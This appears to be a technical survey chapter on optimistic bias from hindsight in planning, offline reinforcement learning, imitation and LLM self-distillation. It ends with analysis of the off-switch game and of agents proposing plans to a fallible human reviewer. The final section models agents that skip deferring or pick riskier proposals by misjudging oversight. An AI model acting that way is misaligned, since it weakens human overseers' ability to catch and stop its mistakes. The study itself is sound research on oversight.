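1. List every one-step belief, together with the starting belief.
2. Give each action at each of these beliefs its value under the fast informed bound.
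3. Apply the formula to the whole list repeatedly, until the values settle or a limit on the number of rounds is reached.
4. For any other belief, apply the formula once, using the stored values.

The procedure starts from an upper bound, so the result is still an upper bound if it stops early. The preparation takes up to the number of actions times the number of observations longer than for the fast informed bound. A three-step delay would further multiply the computation by the square of that factor.

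In a guessing problem from the same paper, the hidden state is X or Y with equal probability. A correct guess earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and either ends the task. The agent can also wait, which switches the state with probability 0.2. Because waiting reveals nothing, the best achievable value is 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.95, QMDP assigns waiting a value of 0.95 because it assumes the agent will see the current state at the next step. Under the fast informed bound, the agent learns only the previous state, which is still correct with probability 0.8, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. Under the tighter bound, the agent waits twice and learns the state from two steps earlier, which is still correct with probability 0.68, so the value is 0.68 × 0.95², or about 0.61.

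This is closer to 0.5, but it is still more than the value of guessing now. An agent that chooses actions by the tighter bound therefore waits, faces the same choice again and earns nothing. With a three-step delay, waiting would still be worth 0.52, so the agent would still wait. It would guess only if the delay were four steps.

Krale and colleagues tighten the bound further without a longer delay. The optimal value is convex in the belief, so if a belief is a mixture of other beliefs, its value is at most the same mixture of their values. Often several mixtures are possible. An optimised version searches for the one that gives the lowest bound, but this usually takes too much computation. The entropy-based bound takes less, because it chooses a mixture only once for each belief, the one with the most weight on uncertain beliefs. In the guessing problem, waiting leaves the starting belief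 unchanged, so this version gives waiting a value of 0.5 × 0.95 and the agent guesses.

The table compares the bounds at the start of five problems. The lower bounds come from SARSOP, a solver that searches the space of beliefs directly.

| Problem | Lower bound from SARSOP | Fast informed bound | Tighter informed bound | Entropy-based bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
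| Tiger | 19.4 | 87.2 | 49.6 | 40.5 |
| 6 × 6 grid, only the column visible | 6.42 | 8.31 | 8.15 | 7.25 |
| RockSample (5,3) | 16.9 | 18.3 | 18.3 | 18.3 |
| Hallway2 | 0.34 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

In RockSample, a robot must find out which rocks are worth collecting, and their quality never changes. Krale and colleagues found little improvement on problems like this, where all the uncertainty is about the initial state. If there is no discounting and waiting carries no penalty, an agent planning with the two-step delay also has no reason to ask about a reviewer's settled preference.

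The agent also fails to solve the tiger problem with a free wait action. Under the tighter informed bound, the estimated value is 63.3 for waiting and 62.3 for listening, so the agent waits forever. Under the entropy-based bound, it listens once, but the estimates are then 42.2 for waiting and 41.7 for listening again, so it waits from then on. Both bounds are much tighter than QMDP's estimate, but the agent never opens a door with either.

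### Comparison with full belief-space search

SARSOP updates the belief after every observation and concentrates on beliefs that a near-optimal policy is likely to reach. It keeps a lower and an upper bound on the value and narrows the gap between them. It solves the tiger problem in under a second, so there is no reason to rely on an optimistic estimate for that problem. On Hallway2, its upper bound was still more than twice its lower bound after an hour.

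Krale and colleagues started SARSOP with their own upper bounds instead of those it normally takes from the fast informed bound. On one maintenance problem, the time to reach a near-optimal solution fell from 616 seconds to 106. On a larger version, the gap between the upper and lower bounds after an hour, as a fraction of the lower bound's size, fell from 0.18 to 0.10.

Preparing the tighter bound doesn't always save time overall. In a problem with about 1,100 states, it left a gap of 0.92 after ten minutes, compared with 0.66 for the fast informed bound, and its gap was only slightly smaller after an hour. On a version of the shared-channel problem, SARSOP took 945 seconds with the entropy-based bound and 45 seconds with the fast informed bound.

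### Using observations only where they matter

Full search takes so long partly because it considers a separate future for every observation. Laouar, Ho and Sunberg (2026), in *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning*, save computation by ignoring observations that would hardly change the agent's expected reward. This makes the estimate too low instead of too high, because an agent can always ignore its observations.

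At each belief, their method compares two values. The closed-loop value V_CL lets the next action depend on the coming observation. The open-loop value V_OL does not. The planner ignores the observation if

V_OL ≥ V_CL − κ |V_CL|,

where κ is a tolerance between 0 and 1. In the tiger problem at even odds, the next growl is worth nothing with two steps left, because the agent needs two matching growls before it opens a door. With three steps left, an agent that uses the growls can expect 2.3, while one that ignores the next growl can expect −2.85.

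Laouar and colleagues prove a limit on the reward lost at a fixed κ. If no single reward is larger than R_max in size, the loss over d steps is at most

κ × R_max/(1 − γ) × (1 − γᵈ)/(1 − γ).

The limit on the loss is proportional to κ, but it can be very loose. With the tiger problem's payoffs, a discount factor of 0.95, 20 steps and κ = 0.01, the limit is about 257, while the achievable value is below 20.

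Computing both values exactly would defeat the purpose, so their planner, VOIMCP, estimates them by tree search. It gives every action two copies, one that uses the resulting observation and one that ignores it, then repeats these steps:

1. Draw a state from the current belief.
2. Move down the tree, each time taking the copy with the highest score. The score is the average reward so far plus a bonus for copies the search has rarely tried. Copies that use the observation lose a fraction κ of the size of their average.
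3. After a copy that uses the observation, follow the branch for that observation. After one that ignores it, follow a single branch shared by all observations.
4. On reaching a new point in the tree, estimate the remaining reward with random moves and update the averages along the path.

The simulator uses the sampled state, but the choices in the tree depend only on past actions and observations, so the plan can't exploit the hidden state.

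Laouar and colleagues ran 1,000 trials on each of three problems, using 100 to 1,000 simulations per decision. In one, a robot chases a moving target among obstacles and can receive about 1.5 million different observations. The other two are tracking a target on a grid and a version of RockSample with many more observations. VOIMCP earned the highest average reward on all three. It also searched deeper than PO-UCT, the standard tree search it builds on.

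A planner that ignored every observation beat PO-UCT on the RockSample problem. When there are many noisy observations and little computing time, looking further ahead can help more than planning a response to each observation. A planner with a bonus for observations that reduce uncertainty did worst on all three problems. Laouar and colleagues attribute this to the planner seeking information irrelevant to the reward.

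VOIMCP did better than the other planners for values of κ from 0.01 to 0.2. Gradually reducing κ during the search makes the estimates converge to the achievable value, and it raised rewards by at most 2.5% to 4.1%, depending on the problem. The researchers warn that the planner may keep ignoring valuable observations if the search has not yet discovered their value. This could happen with the first growl in the tiger problem.

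| Method | Treatment of observations | What it provides | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARSOP | Uses every observation | A policy with a lower and an upper bound | Wide gaps remain on larger problems |
| Tighter informed bound | Uses every observation, then reveals the state two steps late | An upper bound | Requires a list of all one-step beliefs |
| VOIMCP | Ignores observations with little estimated value | A choice of action, without an upper bound | May overlook information that pays off late |

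The experiments don't compare VOIMCP with SARSOP or with a planner based on the tighter informed bound, so they don't show which would earn more on the same problem.

### The optimizer's curse

A planner can also be disappointed when it uses no hindsight. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) consider options whose estimated values contain random errors. Even if each estimate is right on average, the highest one is likely to be too high. Suppose three options are all truly worth 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The expected value of the highest estimate is 3/(2√π), or about 0.85, so a planner that picks that option should expect to get about 0.85 less than estimated.

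The effect shrinks when the options really differ, because the best one then usually wins on merit. The original paper understated how much disappointment remains. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, trace the mistake to an error in their simulation and give new figures:

| Difference between neighbouring true values | Expected disappointment | Probability of choosing the best option |
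|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

For a difference of 1, the original paper had given 0.22 instead of 0.54.

The remedy is to move each estimate towards what one would have expected beforehand, and to move noisy estimates further. If true values vary around a mean m with variance τ², and the error has variance σ², the corrected estimate is

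m + (estimate − m) × τ²/(τ² + σ²).

If m = 0 and τ² = 1, an estimate of 2 with an error variance of 4 becomes 0.4, while an estimate of 1.5 with an error variance of 0.25 becomes 1.2, so the correction reverses their order. If all the errors had the same variance, the correction would change the values but not the order. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler and a similar article from a year later both use hierarchical Bayesian analysis. In that approach, the analyst also estimates m and τ² from the data.

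This correction doesn't remove the inflation from hindsight, because that inflation isn't random error. After a million simulated tosses, the informed coin caller still averages 1, and the variance of that average is 0, so the formula leaves it unchanged. More samples do reduce the optimizer's curse. Averaging 100 independent estimates for each of the three equal options reduces the expected disappointment from 0.85 to 0.085. A penalty for foresight corrects the coin caller's 1 to 0.5, but it doesn't stop a planner from favouring options with lucky errors.

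Both errors can occur at once in hindsight optimisation. Suppose it compares ten equally good actions, using 30 separate futures for each, and the totals have a standard deviation of 1 across futures. Each action's average then has a standard error of 0.18, and the highest of the ten averages is too high by about 0.28, on top of any inflation from hindsight.

Simulating the chosen policy without hindsight corrects for both errors, but only with fresh runs. If a designer simulates several policies and reports the winner's score from the same runs, the optimizer's curse inflates that score again. For example, if three policies each succeed half the time and each is tested on 100 runs, the highest success rate will average about 54%, while new runs of the winning policy would average 50%.

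## Training an agent on outcomes and on better-informed demonstrators

The corrections so far apply to a planner that computes an estimate, but many agents don't plan in this sense. A neural network, for example, can learn from records of past behaviour and then pick each action directly. It can still act as if it had foresight, because its training examples may depend on facts that it won't know when it acts. This happens when the network learns which actions preceded good results, when a method infers actions by assuming success, and when the network copies a demonstrator who knew more.

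### Asking for a high return

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded runs without trying anything itself. One popular approach, used by the 2021 system Decision Transformer, trains a network to predict each recorded action from the state and the return, which is the total reward the run went on to collect. In use, the network receives a high target return, and the agent takes the action the network predicts.

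By Bayes' rule, a perfectly trained network chooses action a with probability

P(a | s, R) = P(R | s, a) β(a | s) / Σ P(R | s, a′) β(a′ | s),

where R is the target return, β(a | s) is how often the recorded agent chose a in state s, and the sum runs over all actions a′. This is the probability that a run with return R contained action a, which can differ greatly from the probability that action a will lead to R.

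*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) demonstrated the difference with a gambling task that offers one choice among three actions. The recorded agent chose each action a third of the time. The table shows the results for a target return of 1.

| Action | Probability of a return of 1 | Share of runs with a return of 1 | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |
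| Mild gamble | 1/2 | 1/3 | −2.5 |
| Wild gamble | 0 | 0 | −5 |

The network takes the mild gamble a third of the time because the comparison leaves out the runs that lost money. It averages 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17, while the safe action guarantees 1. More data would not help, since the network already predicts the recorded actions correctly. In the experiment, with 100,000 recorded steps and the best choice of target, it averaged −0.02. Conservative Q-Learning, a method that estimates the value of each action, averaged 1.0 on the same data.

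This problem is worse when the largest reward is unlikely. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a choice between a guaranteed reward of 10 and a 1% chance of 100. Only the gamble can produce 100, so a network given 100 as its target always gambles and earns an average of 1.

Training of this kind can also teach an agent not to ask questions. Suppose the recorded agents had to submit one of two versions of their work, as in the earlier example. In half of the runs they asked the reviewer first, for a return of 0.9, and in the other half they guessed, for a return of 1 or 0. A network given a target return of 1 always guesses, because no run in which the agent asked reached 1, and it averages 0.5. With a target of 0.9, it would always ask.

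The approach works in a deterministic environment because a series of actions that succeeded once will succeed again. Paster and colleagues point out that most offline benchmarks were deterministic or nearly so, which hid the problem. They prove that a network trained this way can reliably achieve a target only if conditioning on the target leaves the probabilities of the next states unchanged. In the gambling task, conditioning on a return of 1 raises the mild gamble's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1.

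### Removing luck from the target

Paster and colleagues' remedy, ESPER, replaces each run's own return with an average over similar runs:

1. Train one network to sort the runs into clusters by behaviour, and another to predict each next state from the history and the cluster label. Penalise the first network if its labels help the second, so that the labels can't reveal luck.
2. Calculate the average return in each cluster.
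3. Train the action-predicting network as before, but with the cluster's average in place of the run's return.

If the clusters in the gambling task match the three actions, their averages are 1, −2.5 and −5. A lucky gamble is then labeled −2.5, so a target of 1 selects only the safe action.

| Task | Trained on returns | Conservative Q-Learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
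| Connect Four against an erratic opponent | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| Simplified version of the puzzle game 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The highest possible average is 1 in each task. For Connect Four, the paper's text gives the return-trained network's average as no more than 0.2, which doesn't match its table. In the game 2048, using all 5 million steps of data instead of 5% did not improve the return-trained network. ESPER depends on a good model of how states change, and its results can vary with the clusters it happens to find.

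Yang and colleagues also object that ESPER removes luck in the next states but not in the rewards, and that it gives the same label to different behaviours with the same average return. For example, a network trained on runs that pass an obstacle on the left and runs that pass it on the right could mix the two.

Their own method attaches a label z to each run, which may describe the actions to come but not the luck. Two constraints apply at every step t:

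MI(rₜ; z | history, sₜ, aₜ) = 0 and MI(sₜ₊₁; z | history, sₜ, aₜ) = 0.

Mutual information (MI) is 0 when knowing one quantity doesn't help to predict the other. The label may therefore reveal that a run will include the 1% gamble, but not whether the gamble will succeed. To choose an action, the agent draws many labels, estimates the average return for each and follows the one with the highest estimate. The average return is 1 for the gamble's label and 10 for the safe action's, so the agent takes the certain 10.

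Yang and colleagues show that, under these constraints, asking for a high return produces high returns on average. Their implementation enforces the constraints only approximately, through a penalty during training. They report significantly better results than Decision Transformer on tasks with highly random rewards and transitions. Just limiting how much z reveals about the future works less well, because a strict limit also removes information about the actions and a loose one still lets z include information about luck.

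### Conditioning on success changes the assumed odds

A related family of methods treats choosing actions as an inference problem. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) adds a yes-or-no variable to every step, and the probability of "yes" is proportional to the exponential of that step's reward. The method assumes that every variable is "yes" and infers which actions were likely taken. A run's probability is then proportional to its probability before this assumption, multiplied by the exponential of its total reward.

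In a deterministic world, this makes the run with the highest reward the most probable. When chance plays a part, the value of an action becomes

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + log E[ exp V(s′) ].

Suppose an action leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.01 and to a state worth 0 otherwise. The action's average value is 0.1, but the formula gives log(0.01 × e¹⁰ + 0.99) = log 221.3, or about 5.4, so the agent would prefer this gamble to a guaranteed 5.

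The inflation arises because assuming success changes the odds as well as the actions:

P(s′ | s, a, success) = T(s, a, s′) exp V(s′) / E[ exp V(s′) ].

Levine explains that the method treats the agent as having some control over chance and penalises it for departing from the true odds. In this gamble, the method raises the probability of winning 10 from 1% to 99.6%. The average reward under the altered odds is 9.96, and subtracting the penalty of 4.56 gives the score of 5.4. Hindsight optimisation would correctly score the same immediate gamble at 0.1.

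Multiplying all rewards by ten normally makes such an agent choose its best action more consistently, but it also makes the agent more optimistic. The gamble's score rises to 9.54 on the original scale. As the multiplier grows, the agent comes closer to treating the best possible outcome as certain, as the all-outcomes version of FF-Replan does.

Levine's correction holds the dynamics fixed. The method still looks for a distribution over runs that fits the assumption of success, but it may change only the policy. This is a form of variational inference, which searches a restricted set of distributions for the one closest to a target. The value formulas become

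Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + E[ V(s′) ],

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a),

where the sum runs over actions, and the policy takes action a with probability exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). The agent now averages over chance and applies the soft maximum only to its own choices. The table shows the effect when the alternative to the gamble is a certain 1.

| Method | Score of the gamble | Probability of gambling | Average reward |
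|---|---|---|---|
| Odds conditioned on success | 5.4 | 99% | 0.11 |
| Odds held fixed | 0.1 | 29% | 0.74 |

The remaining 29% probability of gambling comes from the corrected method's reward for randomness in the policy, not from optimism. Multiplying the task rewards by ten reduces the probability to about 0.01%. Levine notes that the correction also works if the policy receives only part of the state.

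Holding the odds fixed is harder when the agent hasn't learned them yet. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) presents a modified method for this case, K-learning, and relates it to Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one hypothesis from its belief and acts as if it were true.

### Copying a demonstrator who knows more

In imitation learning, a student network learns to reproduce a teacher's actions. Designers often give the teacher privileged information, such as a complete map, because a teacher that can compute the shortest path is easy to build. The student then learns to copy good actions without seeing the information the teacher used to choose them.

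*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the result with N doors. The first opens with a fixed code, which the student must discover, and gives a reward of 1. One of the others gives 2, the rest give −2, and the good door changes from run to run. The teacher knows which door is good and always opens it, so it never enters the code. The student learns to pick at random among the N − 1 doors without a code, for an average reward of −2(N − 3)/(N − 1). With four doors this is −0.67, although entering the code would give 1 every time.

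They prove that a student with enough capacity learns the teacher's policy averaged over the states it can't tell apart:

π_student(o) = E[ π_teacher(S) | the student observes o ].

In another of their examples, the goal is at one end of a corridor and the student starts in the middle. The teacher knows where the goal is and walks straight to it, going left in half the examples and right in the other half. The student can see only nearby cells, so it learns to step left or right at random until it sees an end. If each end is ten cells away and the student sees one cell ahead, it takes 91 steps on average to reach the goal. Walking to one end and turning back if necessary would take 19 on average, but the student doesn't learn to do this because the teacher never demonstrates a search.

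Designers often follow imitation with reinforcement learning, in which the student tries actions and learns from the rewards. With the doors, this is worse than skipping imitation, because the student must first unlearn its habit of opening the other doors and then find the code by chance. Weihs and colleagues instead combine both kinds of training in proportions that depend on the state:

loss(s) = w(s) × imitation loss + (1 − w(s)) × reinforcement-learning loss.

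They set w by training a second network only to imitate the teacher, using what the student sees. Where this network confidently reproduces the teacher's action, w is close to 1. Where it can't, as with the choice of door, w is close to 0 and the student learns from reward. They report that this method outperformed imitation, reinforcement learning and fixed combinations of the two across 13 tasks, including navigation in simulated homes. The method requires a reward signal and an environment where the student can practise.

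Another remedy is to change the teacher. According to *RAIL* (2026), the gap closes if the teacher's actions don't depend on anything the student can't see. *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026) enforces this condition by training the teacher only on information the student also has. In the tiger problem, a teacher that doesn't know where the tiger is would have to listen, so its examples would include listening.

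### A model that treats its own choice as evidence

A student that also predicts the results of its actions can make a further mistake. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes two boxes, one holding a prize worth 1 and the other a frog worth −1. The prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box, and a sequence model learns from records of the expert's choices and their results.

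The model predicts the records perfectly. It gives each box a probability of 0.5, and once it sees that the expert has opened box 1, it predicts a prize. By Bayes' rule,

P(prize in 1 | expert opens 1) = (1 × 0.5)/(1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5) = 1.

The error appears when the model chooses the box itself. It picks box 1 at random, adds this choice to its history and updates its predictions as if the expert had made it. It then predicts a prize with probability 1, as it would have after picking box 2, but it wins only half the time.

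The repair is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, written do(a), meaning that the action came from outside the process that generated the records. An intervention gives no evidence about its usual causes, so the factor for the expert's choice drops out of Bayes' rule:

P(prize in 1 | do(open 1)) = 0.5.

The expected reward falls from 1 to the correct value of 0. After opening the box, the model can still learn from its contents. Javdani's joystick robot avoided the same error by not using its own movements to infer the user's goal.

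The mistake can persist even when the results contradict it. Ortega and colleagues tested a model on five slot machines, one of which pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with 0.25. The expert in the records picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model tries machine 3 and wins nothing.

| Treatment of the model's own choice | Belief that machine 3 is best, before | After choosing it | After it fails to pay |
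|---|---|---|---|
| As evidence | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| As an intervention | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

When the model treats its choice as evidence, a failed attempt leaves it more confident in machine 3 than it was at the start. In one printed run of 20 rounds, the model chose the same wrong machine 19 times and won only five times. It settled on the best machine in one of three runs. When it treated its choices as interventions instead, it chose the best machine in at least eight of the last ten rounds of all three runs. These runs illustrate the mechanism but are too few to estimate how often it occurs.

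Ortega and colleagues also describe how to train a model to make the correct update:

1. The model predicts the expert's action, then samples an action of its own.
2. The expert reveals what they would have done, and training penalises the model if it gave that action a low probability.
3. The run continues from the model's action, and the model learns to predict the result.

This requires an expert who can respond during training. Fixed records can't show what the expert would have done after the model's mistake. Ortega and colleagues called this an open problem in 2021. They argue that a language model has the same problem when it treats its own earlier sentences as if an informed person had written them. The effect is small if the conversation already reveals the relevant facts.

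They trace the failure of return-conditioned policies to the same cause. The agent chooses its target return, but the network treats the target as an observed fact, so the target becomes false evidence about anything hidden that affects the return.

Treating actions as interventions corrects the model's beliefs but doesn't give it new kinds of action to imitate. The repaired model amounts to Thompson sampling, so it would still never listen in the tiger problem.

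### Language models taught by a copy that has the answer

Self-distillation in language models now raises the question of privileged information in a new form. One copy of a model receives a problem together with its solution or other feedback, and a second copy, which sees only the problem, learns to match the first copy's predictions.

*Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) extends the averaging result to this setting. Under one common training loss, the student does best by matching the teacher's predictions averaged over the solutions that fit what the student has seen. The remaining loss equals the mutual information between the teacher's next word and the solution, given what the student has seen. Having the solution can give the teacher a large advantage. Starting from failed partial answers, a 1.7-billion-parameter model recovered the correct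 answer in 77% of cases with the solution and 37% without it.

Training a model to imitate a better-informed version of itself can make it worse. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter model solve 100 mathematics problems with and without the solution in view. Its responses contained an average of 182.5 words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check" without the solution, and 8.8 with the full solution. They then trained the model on 800 correct answers of one kind or the other and tested it without solutions.

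| Training data | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.8 | 37.9 | 92.2 |
| Correct answers written without the solution | 51.0 | 40.0 | 90.9 |
| Correct answers written with the solution in view | 20.2 | 12.7 | 65.5 |

Every training answer was correct, so checking for correctness would not have revealed the problem. Kim and colleagues conclude that the student copied a confident style that made sense only when the solution was visible, and lost habits that help it notice errors. The guided answers were also about a sixth as long, so this comparison alone doesn't separate the effect of losing doubt from the effect of shorter reasoning.

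The averaging result implies that a student copying a better-informed teacher should become less certain, but Kim's student sounds more certain. These findings are compatible because a student can assign equal probability to "left" and "right" as its next word and still never write "I'm not sure", since the informed teacher never wrote that.

The results of self-distillation differ by subject and model. Kim and colleagues cite gains in chemistry, which they attribute to a narrower range of problems. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, tested two methods on code, science, tool use and mathematics, and found that the reported gains did not consistently carry over to unseen problems. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that the type of privileged information changed the training signal, and that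 the effects varied between models.

The informed copy may not be a better guide. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) let models with and without the solution choose how to continue from about 150 points where an answer had gone wrong. Having the solution raised the success rate by 5.7 percentage points for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, but the changes for models with 4 and 8 billion parameters were small and unreliable. *Beyond Absolute Imitation* (2026) reports that the informed teacher becomes much less reliable as its privileged context gets longer. All these experiments used fairly small models, so the results may not hold for much larger ones.

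### Training on successful transcripts

Developers also train agents on transcripts of earlier runs, often after discarding the failures. *A Survey on the Optimization of Large Language Model-based Agents* (2025) describes several systems that judge transcripts by whether the run succeeded, and notes that early work overlooked the information in failed runs.

Discarding failures doesn't by itself make an agent prefer bad gambles. If success is yes or no, an action's share of the successful runs grows with its probability of success. Suppose the recorded agents asked the reviewer in half of their runs and guessed in the other half, and asking led to accepted work twice as often. If the filter keeps every accepted run, asking accounts for two thirds of the remaining runs. Repeating the process with new runs raises that share to 80%, then 89%. The problem in the gambling task is that the filter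 ignores how much the failed runs lost.

The reviewer accepts every guess in the filtered transcripts, so a model of the environment trained on them would learn to predict acceptance every time. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) avoids this by keeping failed runs in the training data for such a model, because they show how a poor action leads to a bad result.

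Filtering can also remove examples of useful behaviour. *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that work through a command line, warns that keeping only successful runs can discard the failed installations and abandoned repairs from which an agent could learn to diagnose problems. Training on expert examples may not improve how an agent searches. In *Align While Search* (2025), a language model looked for objects in simulated homes. The layout and target changed every time, but only 21% of the model's action sequences were distinct, and it still repeated itself after training on expert runs.

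Reinforcement learning uses failures as well as successes, but it can still reward lucky actions. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (2026) examines a training method that gives a rare action a large bonus if the only run containing it succeeds. As an agent improves, it recovers from more of its mistakes, so more poor actions appear in successful runs. The paper uses the agent's overall success rate as a proxy for these lucky successes, rather than counting lucky actions directly, and this rate rises from 0.125 to 0.883 over 150 training steps.

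Rewarding the final outcome doesn't necessarily teach an agent to seek information. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on two tasks that require gathering information. The model's reward rose, but its measured information-seeking stayed flat or declined. A planner that sees no value in asking would behave similarly, but this result doesn't show that the model overestimated its chance of success.

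Luck can also affect an agent through written notes, without any training. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, had 11 language models write a lesson from a previous run and then choose between two tools in a new session, which included a log of each tool's success rate based on at least 180 runs. After the better tool had failed by chance, models given the resulting lesson chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% for models given an irrelevant note. After the worse tool had succeeded by chance, the lesson had almost no measurable effect of this kind.

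The bias in this experiment was therefore towards abandoning a good choice after bad luck, the opposite of learning only from winning gambles. It was much weaker when the log included a note that failures were independent. Without that note, a model could reasonably take a recent failure as a sign that the tool had stopped working. Asking the models to judge the decision by what the agent knew at the time reduced the rate of wrong choices from 11.6% to 7.5%. Using the same instruction after successes and failures, and allowing the models to answer that no change was needed, reduced it to 3.1%.

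## Estimating what a human overseer will catch

In the examples so far, the reviewer gave a verdict after the agent had acted. A reviewer who checks a proposal beforehand can also stop it, so the value of a proposal depends on how many of the agent's mistakes the reviewer will catch. An agent that overrates its reviewer will propose plans that are good only under careful review. There is no reason for an agent to submit a plan if it thinks the verdict is unrelated to the plan's merits.

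### A reviewer who knows what the agent doesn't

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduce the problem to one decision. A robot can take an action worth U to a human. The robot wants what is best for the human but doesn't know U, which may be negative. It has three options:

- Act without asking, which yields U.
- Shut itself down, which yields 0.
- Defer, by proposing the action and waiting. The human then either allows it, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

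A rational human who knows U allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Deferring is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)], while the better of the other two options is worth max(E[U], 0). The gain from deferring is

Δ = E[ max(U, 0) ] − max( E[U], 0 ).

This is the expected value of perfect information for the choice between acting and stopping. The first term is the hindsight value. The agent can achieve it in this game because the person who makes the final choice knows the facts, so the favourable assumption is correct.

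Their first theorem is that deferring to such a human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. Deferring is still strictly better when the robot is almost sure its action is good, but the gain is small. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, deferring is worth 0.08 more than acting. The gain is 0.40 if the standard deviation is 2, and 0.06 if the mean is also raised to 3.

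The result changes when the human can make mistakes. A robot that is certain of U gains no information from the human, so deferring is at best as good as making the right choice itself, and is worse if the human might choose wrongly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible.

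Between these extremes, they model a human who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The probability that this human allows the action is

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)),

where β measures how error-prone the human is. At β = 0 the human is always right, and as β grows the decision approaches a coin toss. For a normally distributed belief with mean μ and variance σ², their second theorem gives the gain from deferring as

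Δ = σ² E[ π′(U) ] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π′ is the slope of π, and C is the event that the human overrules what the robot would have done alone. The first term is the benefit of a human who is more likely to allow better actions, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second term is the expected loss if the human overruled the robot just as often but at random.

With β = 1, the human allows an action worth 1 about 73% of the time and an action worth −1 about 27% of the time. If the robot's belief about an action's value has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, the gain from deferring is 0.178 − 0.303, or about −0.13, so the robot should act without asking. If the standard deviation is 2, the gain is 0.21, so the robot should defer.

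A designer could make the robot defer more by exaggerating its uncertainty, but this would make it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian belief. Adding more uncertainty made it more inclined to defer but worse at picking which action to propose. The loss in value was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from.

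### Two projects and a fallible reviewer

An agent that can choose what to propose may also choose badly because it misjudges the reviewer. Suppose it can propose one of two projects. Project A gains 10 with probability 0.6 and otherwise loses 10. Project B gains 20 with probability 0.4 and otherwise loses 30. The agent can't tell in advance how either will turn out, and a project the reviewer refuses is worth 0.

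Without review, A is worth 2 on average and B is worth −10. A perfect reviewer removes all the losses, so A is then worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 and B is worth 0.4 × 20 = 8. Now suppose the reviewer errs with probability e either way, refusing a good project or approving a bad one. The values become

A: 6(1 − e) − 4e = 6 − 10e,

B: 8(1 − e) − 18e = 8 − 26e.

| Reviewer's error rate | Value of proposing A | Value of proposing B |
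|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 8 |
| 0.05 | 5.5 | 6.7 |
| 0.125 | 4.75 | 4.75 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 0.4 | 2 | −2.4 |

B is the better proposal only when the error rate e is below 0.125. An agent that assumes perfect review expects 8 from B and proposes it at every error rate. It overestimates B by 26e and A by only 10e, so it ranks B first even when A is better. The overestimate is larger for B, the riskier project, because more of its value depends on the reviewer catching the bad cases.

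The two kinds of error don't matter equally. If the reviewer sometimes refuses good projects but never approves bad ones, the values of A and B shrink in the same proportion, so B stays ahead. If the reviewer makes only the opposite mistake, A becomes better once the reviewer approves more than one bad project in seven. An agent choosing between safe and risky proposals therefore mainly needs to know how often the reviewer approves bad ones.

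The comparison also depends on whether the reviewer is more careful when the stakes are high. Under the formula for π with β = 10, the reviewer decides wrongly on A 27% of the time, but refuses a good B only 12% of the time and approves a bad one only 5% of the time. A is then worth 3.3 and B 6.2. B remains the better proposal until β reaches about 21.6, when the reviewer gets A wrong almost 39% of the time. If people do take more care over large decisions, an error rate measured on small ones could make B look worse than it is. A reviewer who is tired or can't follow a complicated proposal might instead make more mistakes on large decisions than on small ones.

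An agent can also go wrong by treating the reviewer as a fixed part of its environment. If it believes that the reviewer approves with probability p whatever the facts, it values deferring at p × E[U]. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this can never exceed the better of acting and shutting down. An agent that always expects approval (p = 1) values each project the same with or without review, so even a small penalty for asking makes it go ahead without asking.

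| What the agent assumes | What it does | Value it expects | Value it gets if e = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer is always right | Proposes B | 8 | 2.8 |
| The reviewer is wrong 20% of the time | Proposes A | 4 | 4 |
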